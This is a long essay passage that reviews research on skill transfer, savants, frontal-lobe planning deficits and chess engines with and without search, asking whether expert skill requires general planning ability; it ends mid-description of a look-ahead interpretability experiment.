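In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise marking certain kinds of words on printed pages, and tested them on other kinds before and after. One person, W, spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. W's time for the task fell from 617 seconds to 431, and the errors from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, W's time barely fell, from 42 and a half minutes to just under 41, and the errors rose from 15 to 50.

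Five other people practised marking words that contained both *e* and *s*. Afterwards, their accuracy had improved most on words with *s* and *p* and words with *e* and *r*, which each share a letter with the practised pair. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two have "identical elements". They admitted that the experiments were rough. Eight people who had no practice were also 5 to 14% quicker the second time they took some of the tests, though they missed more words.

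A shared element can be larger than a letter, such as a habit. In a companion experiment on judging the areas of rectangles, one person noticed a tendency to guess too low and learned to correct for it, which also helped with other shapes. So the theory allows skills to carry over widely, provided the tasks have a lot in common. Yudkowsky argues that hard tasks draw on the same few deep patterns, which in these terms means that they share many elements. Thorndike and Woodworth's results suggest that people overestimate how much two tasks share, at least when both are called "attention" or "observation".

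### Near and far

Psychologists call it near transfer when a skill carries over to a closely related task, and far transfer when it carries over to a loosely related one. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) illustrates near transfer with someone who knows Samsung phones and can soon use an iPhone. If learning Latin made people better at mathematics, that would be far transfer.

Many cases are harder to classify because tasks can differ in several ways at once. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), by the psychologists Barnett and Ceci, proposes nine dimensions. Six describe the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose (such as a school test or everyday life), whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task, such as writing or speaking. In an example from the website Global Cognition, a student who learns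 to think critically while writing about literature may or may not do so in a science or history assignment. The field changes, but the place and purpose stay the same.

The other three dimensions describe what is supposed to carry over. The skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. The improvement may show up as speed, accuracy or a better approach. The person may have to remember the skill and see that it applies, or only carry it out when told to.

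The runner's switch from memorising digits to consonants was a very small step by this scheme, since almost nothing changed except the material. His skill still didn't carry over.

### Knowing the answer and not using it

The last of those dimensions, whether people have to see for themselves that something applies, matters a great deal. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a patient's stomach tumour with rays but spare the healthy tissue around it. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their way, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

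Before seeing the puzzle, some people read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Many roads led to it, all of them mined so that a small group could pass but a large force would set off the mines. The general split his army into small groups, one for each road, and had them all arrive at the same time.

In one experiment, 76% of the people who read the fortress story and were told to use it found at least the main idea of the solution, compared with 8% of those who read no story. With a different story that had the same kind of solution but a less similar problem, the figure was 49%. In another experiment, people memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a memory test. Of the 12 who then got a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 solved the puzzle.

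Far fewer people solved the puzzle without a hint. Pedone (2001) summarises Gick and Holyoak's experiments: about 10% of people solved it with no story, about 30% after reading the story, and roughly another 50% once they had a hint. So about half the participants remembered the story and could apply it, but didn't think to do so without the hint. In a later experiment with the same puzzle, the story didn't help at all after a six-minute gap and a change of setting. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, describes the same thing in classrooms, where students often know a concept but don't realise that it applies to the problem they are working on.

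People also carry over bad ideas. When Gick and Holyoak asked participants to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 of 45 suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Ten of those 24 then suggested spreading the ray treatment out over time, which would do as much harm to the healthy tissue as to the tumour. Only three of the other 21 suggested it.

These experiments give a little support to Yudkowsky's view that small changes can be enough to turn one skill into another, since one sentence of advice raised people's success rate from about 30% to about 80%. So when someone fails to use a skill in a new field, that doesn't show the skill is useless there. But the people in these experiments only had to apply a single idea they had just read. A chess master relies on a huge store of chess patterns, and a hint can't make those fit another subject.

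### Chess, music and memory training

Chess players and musicians score higher on intelligence tests than other people, on average. Chess and music may make people cleverer, or clever people may be more likely to take them up and stick with them. To find out which, researchers have to teach one group and compare it with another that doesn't get the lessons.

Sala and Gobet combined the results of such studies in children and young adolescents. They also included studies of training in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. The outcomes were skills the training hadn't covered, such as reasoning, mathematics and reading. The table gives the benefits in standard deviations. For chess, the overall figure of 0.34 means the average child in the chess groups did better than about 63% of the children in the comparison groups.

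| Training | All studies | Comparison group did nothing special | Comparison group did another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The last column is the most important. Suppose a school starts a chess club and the children's mathematics scores go up. Chess may have helped, but the children may also have enjoyed doing something new, liked the instructor, or tried harder on the second test because everyone expected them to improve. A comparison group that carries on as usual gets none of these other boosts, so the difference between the groups includes them. Giving the comparison group drama lessons provides both groups with novelty and attention, so the remaining difference is closer to the effect of chess itself. For music and working memory training, almost no difference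 remained in this kind of comparison.

The studies could detect a benefit when there was one. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer) by 0.46 standard deviations compared with passive control groups and 0.44 compared with active ones. Gains on less related tasks (far transfer) mostly disappeared when the comparison was with active groups.

Sala and Gobet report a similar pattern for commercial brain training and action video games. An ability can predict success in another field even if training it doesn't improve performance there. For example, spatial ability predicts success in mathematics and improves with practice, but attempts to raise mathematical ability through spatial training had failed.

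In 2019 the same two researchers and several colleagues combined ten sets of studies, adding video games for adults and exercise games for older people. The whole project had nearly 22,000 participants, and the average far-transfer benefit was 0.12. It fell to 0.04 when they kept only the studies with active comparison groups, and to zero when they also corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The type of training made no detectable difference. *Near and far transfer* (Bigand and Tillmann, 2021) notes that the researchers concluded that this lack of generalisation is "an invariant of human cognition".

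These studies don't support so strong a conclusion. The typical group had only about 20 people, while detecting a benefit of 0.3 reliably would take about 175 per group. Combining small studies helps, but only nine chess studies were good enough to include, and only three of those had active comparison groups. Barnett and Ceci had already called it misguided to estimate a single figure for far transfer, because the studies differ along so many dimensions. An average of zero could hide a few kinds of training that work, though the results varied so little that large exceptions among the programmes tested are unlikely.

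### Chess lessons in English schools

In the largest test of chess lessons, researchers at the Institute of Education in London randomly chose which classes of nine- and ten-year-olds would get 25 to 30 hours of chess over a school year. About 1,965 children had the lessons and 1,900 didn't. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups did equally well in national tests of mathematics, science and literacy.

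The comparison group did nothing special, but that matters less here than usual, because extra enthusiasm among the chess pupils would normally exaggerate the benefit of chess, and the trial found no benefit. The delay before testing is a bigger weakness, because chess might have helped at first and the benefit might have worn off before anyone measured it. The mathematics test was also rather easy for many of the children. About half scored above 75%, so the best pupils had little room to show a gain. The trial is good evidence that an ordinary year of chess lessons has no lasting effect on school results, but it provides little evidence about what several years of serious play might do.

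### Two kinds of arithmetic

Skills can fail to carry over even within one school subject. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience.

Researchers posing as customers bought odd quantities from the working children. A researcher might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out the total, 16 + 21 = 37 rupees, and then the change. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the children got such problems right by the second try, mostly in their heads. But only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test, although most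 had stayed in school long enough to be taught how.

The schoolchildren had the opposite problem. In Delhi, 56% could do the written division, compared with 15% of the working children. But when the researchers set up a pretend market with a time limit and no pen and paper, only 10% of the schoolchildren could give the right change. Both groups also heard a story about a boy who goes to market with 200 rupees and buys two vegetables, and had to say how much he had left. On the first attempt, 36% of the working children and 1% of the schoolchildren got it right.

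Banerjee and colleagues think the children's methods explain the result. Many working children broke a hard sum into easy ones, such as computing 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus 43. Schoolchildren relied on written procedures they hadn't fully mastered, and some turned multiplication into long strings of additions or counted tally marks. Both groups were doing arithmetic, but they followed different steps, so their methods had fewer elements in common than the word "arithmetic" implies. The same could be true of two tasks that both involve "planning".

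The working children did gradually worse as problems became less familiar. In Delhi, 96% could work out the total for goods they sold at the usual price, and 88% could do so at a new price. The share fell to 69% when a second item was added, and to 61% when the goods were also sold in unfamiliar units. Part of this drop must come from the extra steps, since longer sums give more chances for mistakes.

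Unlike the people with the tumour puzzle, these children didn't improve when given a hint. Advice to round the numbers, or to imagine an abstract sum as a market sale, changed the working children's results by no more than two percentage points. Schoolchildren who got a hint with their second attempt did no better than those who tried again without one. Encouragement made working children less stressed but no more accurate, and rewards didn't help either group. So the children were not simply overlooking something they could already do.

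The researchers couldn't assign children to work in markets, and the two groups differed in other ways. For example, the Delhi schoolchildren had on average completed one more grade than the working children. Comparing the working children with each other avoids some of these differences. Those still in school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the story about the boy at the market.

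Still, the title goes a little too far. When the researchers read out abstract subtraction and division problems and allowed pen and paper, 45% of working children solved them, compared with 59% of schoolchildren. Some of what the working children knew was evidently useful in both settings.

### Where learning does seem to spread

Bigand and Tillmann argue that music is an exception, and that Sala and Gobet missed it because they relied on unfair comparisons. In some music studies, the comparison group had practised the skill that the test measured. For example, one group of children learned music while another did exercises with the sounds of words, and then both groups took a test on the sounds of words. If the music group did as well as the other group, that would be impressive, but the analysis would record it as no benefit.

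Bigand and Tillmann reanalyzed the data from a 2020 analysis by Sala and Gobet, which had found that music training had a benefit of 0.18 overall but only 0.06 with active comparison groups. They removed 21 of the 254 results because the comparison group had trained on something very close to the test. The overall benefit rose to 0.21, then to 0.23 after they also dropped a few unusual results and the studies that hadn't tested children beforehand. In the 21 removed results, the music groups did slightly worse than the directly trained groups, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

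The complaint about unfair comparisons is a good one, and it weakens the claim that music training has no effect. The new figure of 0.23 is less convincing, because it mixes active and passive comparison groups. Bigand and Tillmann found no significant difference between the two types, but studies this small could easily miss a real one. They say new, better-controlled studies are needed to show that music causes the benefit. Even if it does, the gain is modest and was measured on tests of memory, language and reasoning, which fall far short of general planning ability.

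Reading gives a clearer example of learning that carries over to another subject. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analysed a trial in 30 American schools. Children in half of the trial followed a reading programme about science and social studies for three years, while the others got only the last year. The full programme improved reading, and it also improved mathematics scores 14 months after it ended.

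Gilbert and Kim estimate that better reading accounts for about half of the gain in mathematics. This fits the idea of shared elements well, because the mathematics tests consisted mostly of word problems. To work out how many cartons of milk a cafeteria manager ordered on Thursday, a child must first understand the question. The other half is unexplained and could include something more general. Gilbert and Kim nevertheless call far transfer "elusive" and describe recent findings as mixed.

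Schooling as a whole is probably the best evidence that training can raise general ability. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, which Gilbert and Kim list among the evidence for far transfer, found that extra years of education raise intelligence scores. Some of the increase may come from skills that schools teach and intelligence tests use, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and working steadily through a list of questions. School is also broad training, since pupils spend thousands of hours on many subjects. So even if the whole increase were in general ability, it would only suggest that broad training produces broad ability. Language models learn from text on almost everything, so in this respect they are more like schoolchildren than like children who take chess lessons.

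### Does skill create general ability, or depend on it?

Training in one narrow skill rarely makes people better at unrelated things. This is evidence against the idea that getting good enough at chess would give someone general ability and make them a good planner in every field, but it isn't evidence that a mind without general ability could become good at chess.

Everyone in these experiments started with general ability. A nine-year-old who starts chess lessons can already plan how to spend pocket money or get to a friend's house. The child may use that ability to understand the rules, work out why a game went wrong and decide what to practise, while the practice itself adds only knowledge of chess. In that case, the lessons would not improve the child's mathematics, which is what the English trial found, even though the child needed general ability to learn chess. The trial would have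 had the same result if general ability had played no part in learning the game.

This also limits what the experiments can show about Yudkowsky's argument. He was talking about what a network that starts with nothing would learn from training, whereas people already have most of the abilities he thinks hard tasks share. That may be why chess lessons add so little. Still, if chess exercised those abilities heavily, practice should strengthen them at least a bit, and the better studies have found hardly any sign of that.

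Most of these studies tested people soon after training and measured how well they did on a new task, not how quickly they could learn it. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes school superintendents who cared more about whether students could "learn for themselves" after leaving school. A chess player might do no better than anyone else on the first day of a new game but improve faster over the following month, and most of these tests would miss that improvement. The studies also concentrated on reasoning, memory and school subjects, and seldom asked people to plan anything. Researchers could fill both gaps by training one group on a game such as four-in-a-row and another, for the same number of hours, on a game that needs no looking ahead. They could then give both groups an unfamiliar planning problem, like scheduling a day's deliveries, and compare how fast they improve at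 it.

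## Can a person be an expert without being able to plan?

The trial of chess lessons didn't show whether the children needed general ability to learn the game, and studies of ordinary adult experts can't easily show whether those experts rely on general planning. A chess master may use general planning at the board without noticing, perhaps when choosing a long endgame against a tired opponent, or general planning may contribute nothing to the master's chess.

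### From human experts to other minds

The argument from human experts to machines runs roughly like this:

1. Every ordinary human expert has general planning ability.
2. So human experts need general planning ability for their skill.
3. Whatever human experts need for a skill, any other system with that skill needs too.
4. So a machine with the same skill must have general planning ability.

The argument fails at step 2. Nearly all adults can plan, including those who are bad at chess, so every grandmaster would be able to plan whether or not chess required it, just as every grandmaster can recognise faces, which chess does not require.

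Step 3 could be false even if step 2 were true, because a program's developers can do the planning that a human learner may have to do alone. Stockfish is a counterexample to the conclusion, but it doesn't show whether human players need general planning.

The same gap weakens the opposite argument. If a master says that good moves simply come to mind, general planning may still have helped the master develop that intuition. To find out whether people need general planning to become experts, researchers have to compare people who differ in general ability, or find someone who has the skill but can't plan.

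### Intelligence and chess

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies of 1,779 people. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlations with short-term memory, mental speed and general knowledge were almost the same. Squaring 0.24 gives about 0.06, so each of these abilities accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in chess skill. For fluid reasoning, the studies included enough results to compare groups:

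| Group | Correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill |
|---|---|
| Young people | 0.32 |
| Adults | 0.11 |
| Players without a ranking | 0.32 |
| Ranked players | 0.14 |
| Samples with an average rating below 2000 | 0.10 |
| Samples with an average rating of 2000 or more | −0.10 |

The figures for adults and for the two rating bands are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that general ability matters for beginners, but that experts gradually acquire special mechanisms that replace it. The table fits that view, but Burgoyne and colleagues give reasons for caution. All the adults had rankings and most of the young people didn't, so age and level are hard to separate. The studies also used ratings to measure the skill of ranked players, but a chess test for nearly all the others. A chess test may resemble an intelligence test more than a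 tournament does, which could raise the correlation for beginners.

Another problem is restricted range, which lowers correlations here much as it may have done in the studies of doctors. Ratings in the ranked samples had an average standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 in Elo's system. The usual correction, if *r* is the observed correlation and *u* is the full spread divided by the sample's spread, is

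corrected *r* = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

With *r* = 0.14 and *u* = 200/148 = 1.35, the corrected figure is 0.19, so the narrow range of ratings explains only a small part of the gap between 0.14 and 0.32.

Selection by intelligence may explain more. In the five studies that reported IQ, the average was 120.5, higher than about 91% of the population. Elite young players in Belgium scored about one standard deviation above average on a test that mainly reflects fluid reasoning. An earlier review concluded that people with high ability are more attracted to chess, and less able players may also be more likely to give up. The American Council on Science and Health's *Chess Success* quotes the suggestion that top players are "a winnowed distribution of cognitive ability". But IQs in the five studies varied about as much as in the general population, so selection can't have been very strong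 in those samples as a whole.

Selection can even reverse a correlation. If a player needs ten points to reach a high level, and can earn them through reasoning ability or practice, someone with seven points for reasoning needs only three for practice, while someone with four needs six. Among players who have just reached the level, the brighter ones have practised less, and if practice then matters more for further progress, they may be the weaker players. Something like this could explain one group of elite players in whom IQ and chess skill correlated at −0.51. Including that group lowered the average correlation for full IQ tests from 0.24 to 0.10.

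These results give little reason to think the best players are best because they are the most intelligent. They leave open whether someone with very low general ability could become a strong player, because the studies include few or no such people. The studies also don't measure planning directly. People taking an intelligence test are given the problem and what counts as an answer, but someone planning a day has to work out much of this alone.

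### Brain injury and everyday planning

People with certain brain injuries can score well on intelligence tests and still plan poorly in everyday life. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three people whose injuries involved the front part of the brain. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception. Two also did well on a range of other tests meant to detect this kind of damage.

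Shallice and Burgess then gave them several fairly simple jobs to fit into 15 to 30 minutes. In one test, they had to run errands on a London shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles and finding out what they would need to know to send a postcard, while spending as little as possible. In another, they had to divide their time among six tasks. All three patients had severe difficulty, typically because they spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess think the patients formed intentions but failed to remember them when they needed to act. Someone with this problem might decide to buy the bread after the pastilles, but not remember to do so when passing the bakery.

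Later studies suggest that this was not peculiar to three people. *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* reports that an easier version of the errands test distinguished a broader group of neurological patients from healthy people, even after allowing for differences in IQ. According to *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, lower fluid intelligence entirely explains why patients with frontal damage do badly on some standard tests, such as working out a changing rule for sorting cards, but it doesn't explain their difficulty juggling several tasks.

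So a person can reason well on a test and still be very bad at organising a morning. This is a reason not to treat the chess correlations as evidence about planning. But doing well on an intelligence test is not an expert skill, and doesn't show that a patient could still do skilled work.

The case of an accountant known as EVR comes closer to testing this. In *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022) report that he kept an IQ of over 130 after an operation removed tissue from the front of his brain. But simple everyday tasks took him hours, and whatever accounting knowledge he kept was no longer enough for him to do his job adequately.

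It is unclear how common such cases are. Newstead and colleagues found only 28 relevant documents, including newspaper articles. Only seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000. Many later articles cited the same few patients or one another. The number of articles therefore exaggerates the amount of evidence, though the original observations may still be correct.

### An architect who could no longer design

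In 2000 the neuropsychologists Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman described an architect with damage to the front of his brain. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* reports that the architect scored average or better on a wide range of tests, but could no longer produce designs and had to retire. He still had his professional knowledge, but he couldn't carry through a design task that Goel and Grafman gave him.

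The patient kept his knowledge about buildings but lost the skill of designing them. If anything, his case supports the view that some professional skills need planning, rather than showing expertise without it. A client who asks for a family house leaves hundreds of things undecided. The architect has to work out what the client needs, try an arrangement of rooms, notice that it puts the kitchen on the dark side, and revise it without losing track of the budget. The patient's difficulty is what we would expect if design depends on open-ended planning, but we can't conclude from one patient that every architect needs the ability he lost, or that he lost only one ability.

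Goel, Gossai and colleagues followed up this case in *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning*, a study of people with damage to various parts of the brain. Damage to the very front of the right side impaired planning for realistic problems, but not performance on "tower" puzzles. In these puzzles, a person moves discs or balls between pegs, one at a time, to reach a target arrangement. The rules are fixed, everything relevant is in view, and the person has to look a few moves ahead.

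Some planning inside a bounded task can therefore survive an injury that impairs open-ended planning. At least for puzzles of this kind, this is evidence against claim (b), that the skill uses planning that works in any domain. Chess resembles a tower puzzle more than architecture, so a similar injury might leave a master's chess largely intact. But master chess is far harder than tower puzzles and may depend more on the damaged region.

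A chess master with the architect's injury would be a much better test. If she kept her old rating but couldn't organise a morning's errands, that would show that chess skill can remain after most general planning ability is lost, though not that she could have learned chess in that condition. None of these studies includes such a player, and injuries confined to the very front of the brain are rare.

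### Calendar savants

To see whether someone can acquire a skill without general planning, we need to study people who had low general ability before they learned it. The nearest cases are savants, who have one striking ability alongside autism or a learning disability. The most common skill among autistic savants is naming the day of the week for a date such as 6 June 1977.

In *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, Kennedy and Squire questioned a boy of nine or ten and a man in his thirties. The boy gave the right day of the week for 82% of dates between 1993 and 1998, taking about four and a half seconds on average. The man was right for 78% of dates between 1971 and 1999, taking about five and a half seconds. Guessing would give 14%.

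This takes less calculation than one might think. New Year's Day can fall on any of seven weekdays, and the year may or may not be a leap year, so there are only 14 possible calendars. Kennedy and Squire think that both savants had memorised them. If the savants had instead counted from a few remembered dates, they should have become slower and less accurate as the dates got further away, and they didn't. The boy also learned a new year during the study, when his accuracy for 1993 rose from 37% to 96% within two and a half weeks.

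The two differed in how flexibly they could use what they knew. The boy had only guessed at dates in a particular year, but after seeing one month's calendar page for one second, he could answer 94% of questions about other dates in that year. The man looked at the pages for 10 to 30 seconds and got 35% right.

Neither seemed to know that the calendar repeats every 28 years. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day, so each date falls one weekday later the next year, and a leap year adds another day. Over 28 years with seven leap years, the shift is 28 + 7 = 35 days, or five weeks. Savants who know this can cover a much longer period by adding or subtracting 28. Kennedy and Squire mention one, Donny, who could handle any year from 1 to 9999. Other researchers attribute his ability to many memorised dates, some arithmetic and some knowledge of the calendar's rules.

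Researchers disagree about how much calendar calculation depends on memory. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* argues that savants absorb the rules from a few calendars without being able to state them. It notes that they can also answer in reverse, such as by listing the years in which March begins on a Friday. There may be no single method, since *Two Day-Date Processing Methods in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator* describes two in the same man.

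General ability still seems to help. *Calendrical calculation and intelligence* (O'Connor et al., 2000) reports on ten calendar savants with IQs between 50 and 97. Those with higher IQs were more accurate and knew more of the calendar's regularities, and the paper concludes that the talent "depends on intelligence". Earlier work had found no such relation, and ten people are too few to settle whether it exists. Even if it does, some of the savants acquired the skill with IQs far below average.

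Calendar calculation is also easier to learn than it looks. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, people who were neither autistic nor savants reached about 75% accuracy after 35 minutes of teaching. Tes' *It will happen on the 32nd of the month* describes a Princeton mathematics professor who invented a method as a teenager and was faster than all but one of six savants. According to Neuroscience News (2013), Yusnier Viera, who is not autistic, holds world records for naming the weekday of any date in the past 400 years and answers in under a second. Donny, a savant, covers a longer span and has been similarly fast, so a savant can perform at about the level of the best ordinary calculators.

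The savants are more useful as evidence on claim (d), that acquiring a skill takes general planning. Tes reports that the ability often appears suddenly between the ages of five and eight, apparently without teaching. The student who learned to recall 80 digits had to keep revising his method, but a child fascinated by calendars may get thousands of hours of practice without planning to improve. If so, (d) is false for at least this human skill.

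But a person with a low IQ may still be able to plan, just as Shallice and Burgess's patients could have high IQs and still struggle to run errands. None of these studies gave savants a comparable test. Naming a weekday also takes only recall and perhaps a little arithmetic, not a choice between actions. A person who could learn to do that without planning might still need planning to become good at chess.

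## Chess networks with and without search

Chess programs lack the general intelligence that complicates studies of human experts. Researchers can also turn off a program's search without changing the rest of it, which they can't do with a grandmaster. This lets them measure how much of the program's strength comes from looking ahead and how much comes from judging the current position.

### How Stockfish and Leela choose a move

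Stockfish searches many moves deep and uses alpha-beta pruning to skip much of the search. Suppose the engine has found that castling keeps the game level, and then considers a pawn capture. If the first opposing reply it examines wins a rook for nothing, the capture is worse than castling, so the engine can reject it without examining the other replies.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. It examines far fewer positions than Stockfish, but with a much larger network. For each position, the network produces a *policy*, which gives every legal move a probability, and a *value*, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search runs repeated simulations. Each starts from the current position and follows moves that have a high probability or have worked well so far, until it reaches a position the network hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates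 that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of each move along the way. If the policy gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, the search tries it only a few times at first, but if the results are good, its average rises and the search tries it more often. When the search ends, Leela plays the move it tried most often.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites an April 2026 rating list that has Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. Stockfish 19 has since gained up to 44 points over Stockfish 18. The website Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026) lists Stockfish 19 at 3905, a number its owner chose to fix the scale.

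With its 208-point lead in the April list, Stockfish would be expected to take about 77% of the points against Leela. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that it took 57.5 out of 100 in one championship final, which corresponds to a lead of only about 53 points. Different hardware, time limits and opening positions could all contribute to the gap. Like Stockfish, Leela is far stronger than any human and plans within the game, so claim (a), planning inside the task, is true of it too.

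### Removing the search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program could play without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move, which a single process would have needed about 24 years to compute. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. It had 270 million parameters, or adjustable settings.

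The program gives the network the position together with each legal move in turn, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It doesn't generate the opponent's replies. In a typical position it runs the network about 30 times, while Stockfish might examine millions of positions.

The network can't have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches one that nobody has played before. Ruoss and colleagues also tested it on 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates.

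In blitz games on Lichess, where each player has only a few minutes, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. Humans on the site mostly play other humans, and programs mostly play other programs, so the two ratings may not be comparable. Programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. Humans also tend to resign when losing badly, while programs play on, which exposes a weakness in how the network finishes games.

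That weakness comes from having no plan. The network sorts its estimates of winning chances into 128 bands, and several winning moves may fall into the top one. In one game against a human, a smaller version with 9 million parameters could have forced checkmate in three moves, but chose a move that forced it in five. Since these networks carry no plan from one move to the next, the network might choose a different route to checkmate on the next turn, and then another, until it made a mistake. To avoid this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish when the network's five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%. The Lichess ratings therefore include a little help from search, though only in positions that were already winning.

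Their tournament between programs gives a cleaner comparison, because it includes the same networks with and without search:

| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela gained 566 points over its policy alone. By the Elo formula, its expected score against the version without search is

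1 / (1 + 10^(−566/400)) = 0.96

So the searching version should take about 96 points out of 100. Four hundred simulations is also a small search for a modern engine. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives one network a rating of 1658 when it plays from its policy alone and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The gains shrink as the search grows, and the last tenfold increase added 137 rating points.

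The quality of the network still matters when a program uses search. When the developers trained a much smaller network to copy the larger one, the copy reached a rating of only 2873 with 100,000 searches. The larger network was stronger than that with 10,000. This fits the account of human chess in which players use pattern recognition to decide which lines to examine.

Recognition sometimes correctly judges a position that search misjudges. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break. The paper's network gave a probability of 93% to the only move that saved the game, and rated a draw as the most likely result. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored the position as an easy win for itself, and its score stayed high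 for more than 100 moves. If a search ends before the attack has visibly failed, it can detect the fortress only if the network that scores the final positions recognises it.

### Is play without search superhuman?

Networks without search have improved since 2024, but not by enough to settle the question. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed around the layout of the chessboard and trained on games that Leela played against itself. The network was rated 2374 when it played the move with the highest probability, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best. The 2024 network is rated 2299 on the same scale. Stockfish 16, with a second and a half per position, was rated 2935 on roughly that scale, so the best of these networks would take only about 6% of the points against it.

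These ratings, like those of other engines, can't be compared directly with human ratings. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call such networks master strength because they think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence. The networks have played humans only in online blitz and in a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Online ratings are well above in-person tournament ratings. Nobody has tested the networks in slow games, where a human has time to calculate.

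Play without search is therefore very strong, perhaps at grandmaster level in blitz, but nobody has shown that it is superhuman. A match at tournament speed against several grandmasters would be a much better test. The same networks contribute to superhuman play when combined with search. Monroe and colleagues' design raised Leela's strength by more than 100 points, and versions of Leela that used it finished ahead of Stockfish in three computer tournaments.

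### Planning done in advance

A network can play well without searching partly because it was trained on the results of another program's search. Ruoss and colleagues, who used Stockfish as that program, call this *amortised planning*. Their network does more than look up stored answers, because it also gives good answers for positions that Stockfish never examined.

The network was still much weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied its training estimates. Their tournament ratings were 2299 and 2711, so the network should take only about 9% of the points against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the program it learns from. If they are right, using this method to get superhuman answers in a new field would require an existing source of superhuman answers.

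Leela's network learns from games it plays against itself, so nobody has to supply examples of good play. The network starts out random and uses search to help choose its moves. Search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so developers train the network to predict which moves the search visited most. The improved network then makes the next search better. The network's skill therefore still depends on a great deal of search.

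Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve one of these networks without any more search. They had copies of it play each other, with one evaluation per position, and rewarded moves that improved the predicted result. After about 2,000 rounds of adjustment, the highest-rated version had gained about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of eight. It took 52% of the points against the original in 1,000 games. This was a short experiment on a network that was already very strong, so it doesn't show that training without search can't work. The strongest chess networks still have search somewhere in their training history.

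This bears on claim (d), that acquiring or building a skill takes general planning even if using it doesn't. Stockfish computed the training values by planning, but it can plan only in chess. The general planning came from the people who decided which games to use, how long Stockfish should spend on each move and what to do when the network failed to finish its games. So (d) is true of these networks, but only because of the people who built them. Nothing in the results suggests that the network had to acquire general planning ability, or that Stockfish needed any.

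### Looking ahead inside a network

A program that runs no search might still look ahead. A transformer processes a position in a series of layers, and an early layer might represent a future move that later layers use to choose the current one. Researchers call this *learned look-ahead*.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker one couldn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should internally represent the rook's move to h4.

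The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test the squares one at a time:

1. They made a slightly altered copy of the position, such as one with a piece removed. They picked changes that greatly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the difference would be one that only a deeper analysis would notice.
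2. They ran the network on the original position, but in one layer they replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered copy.
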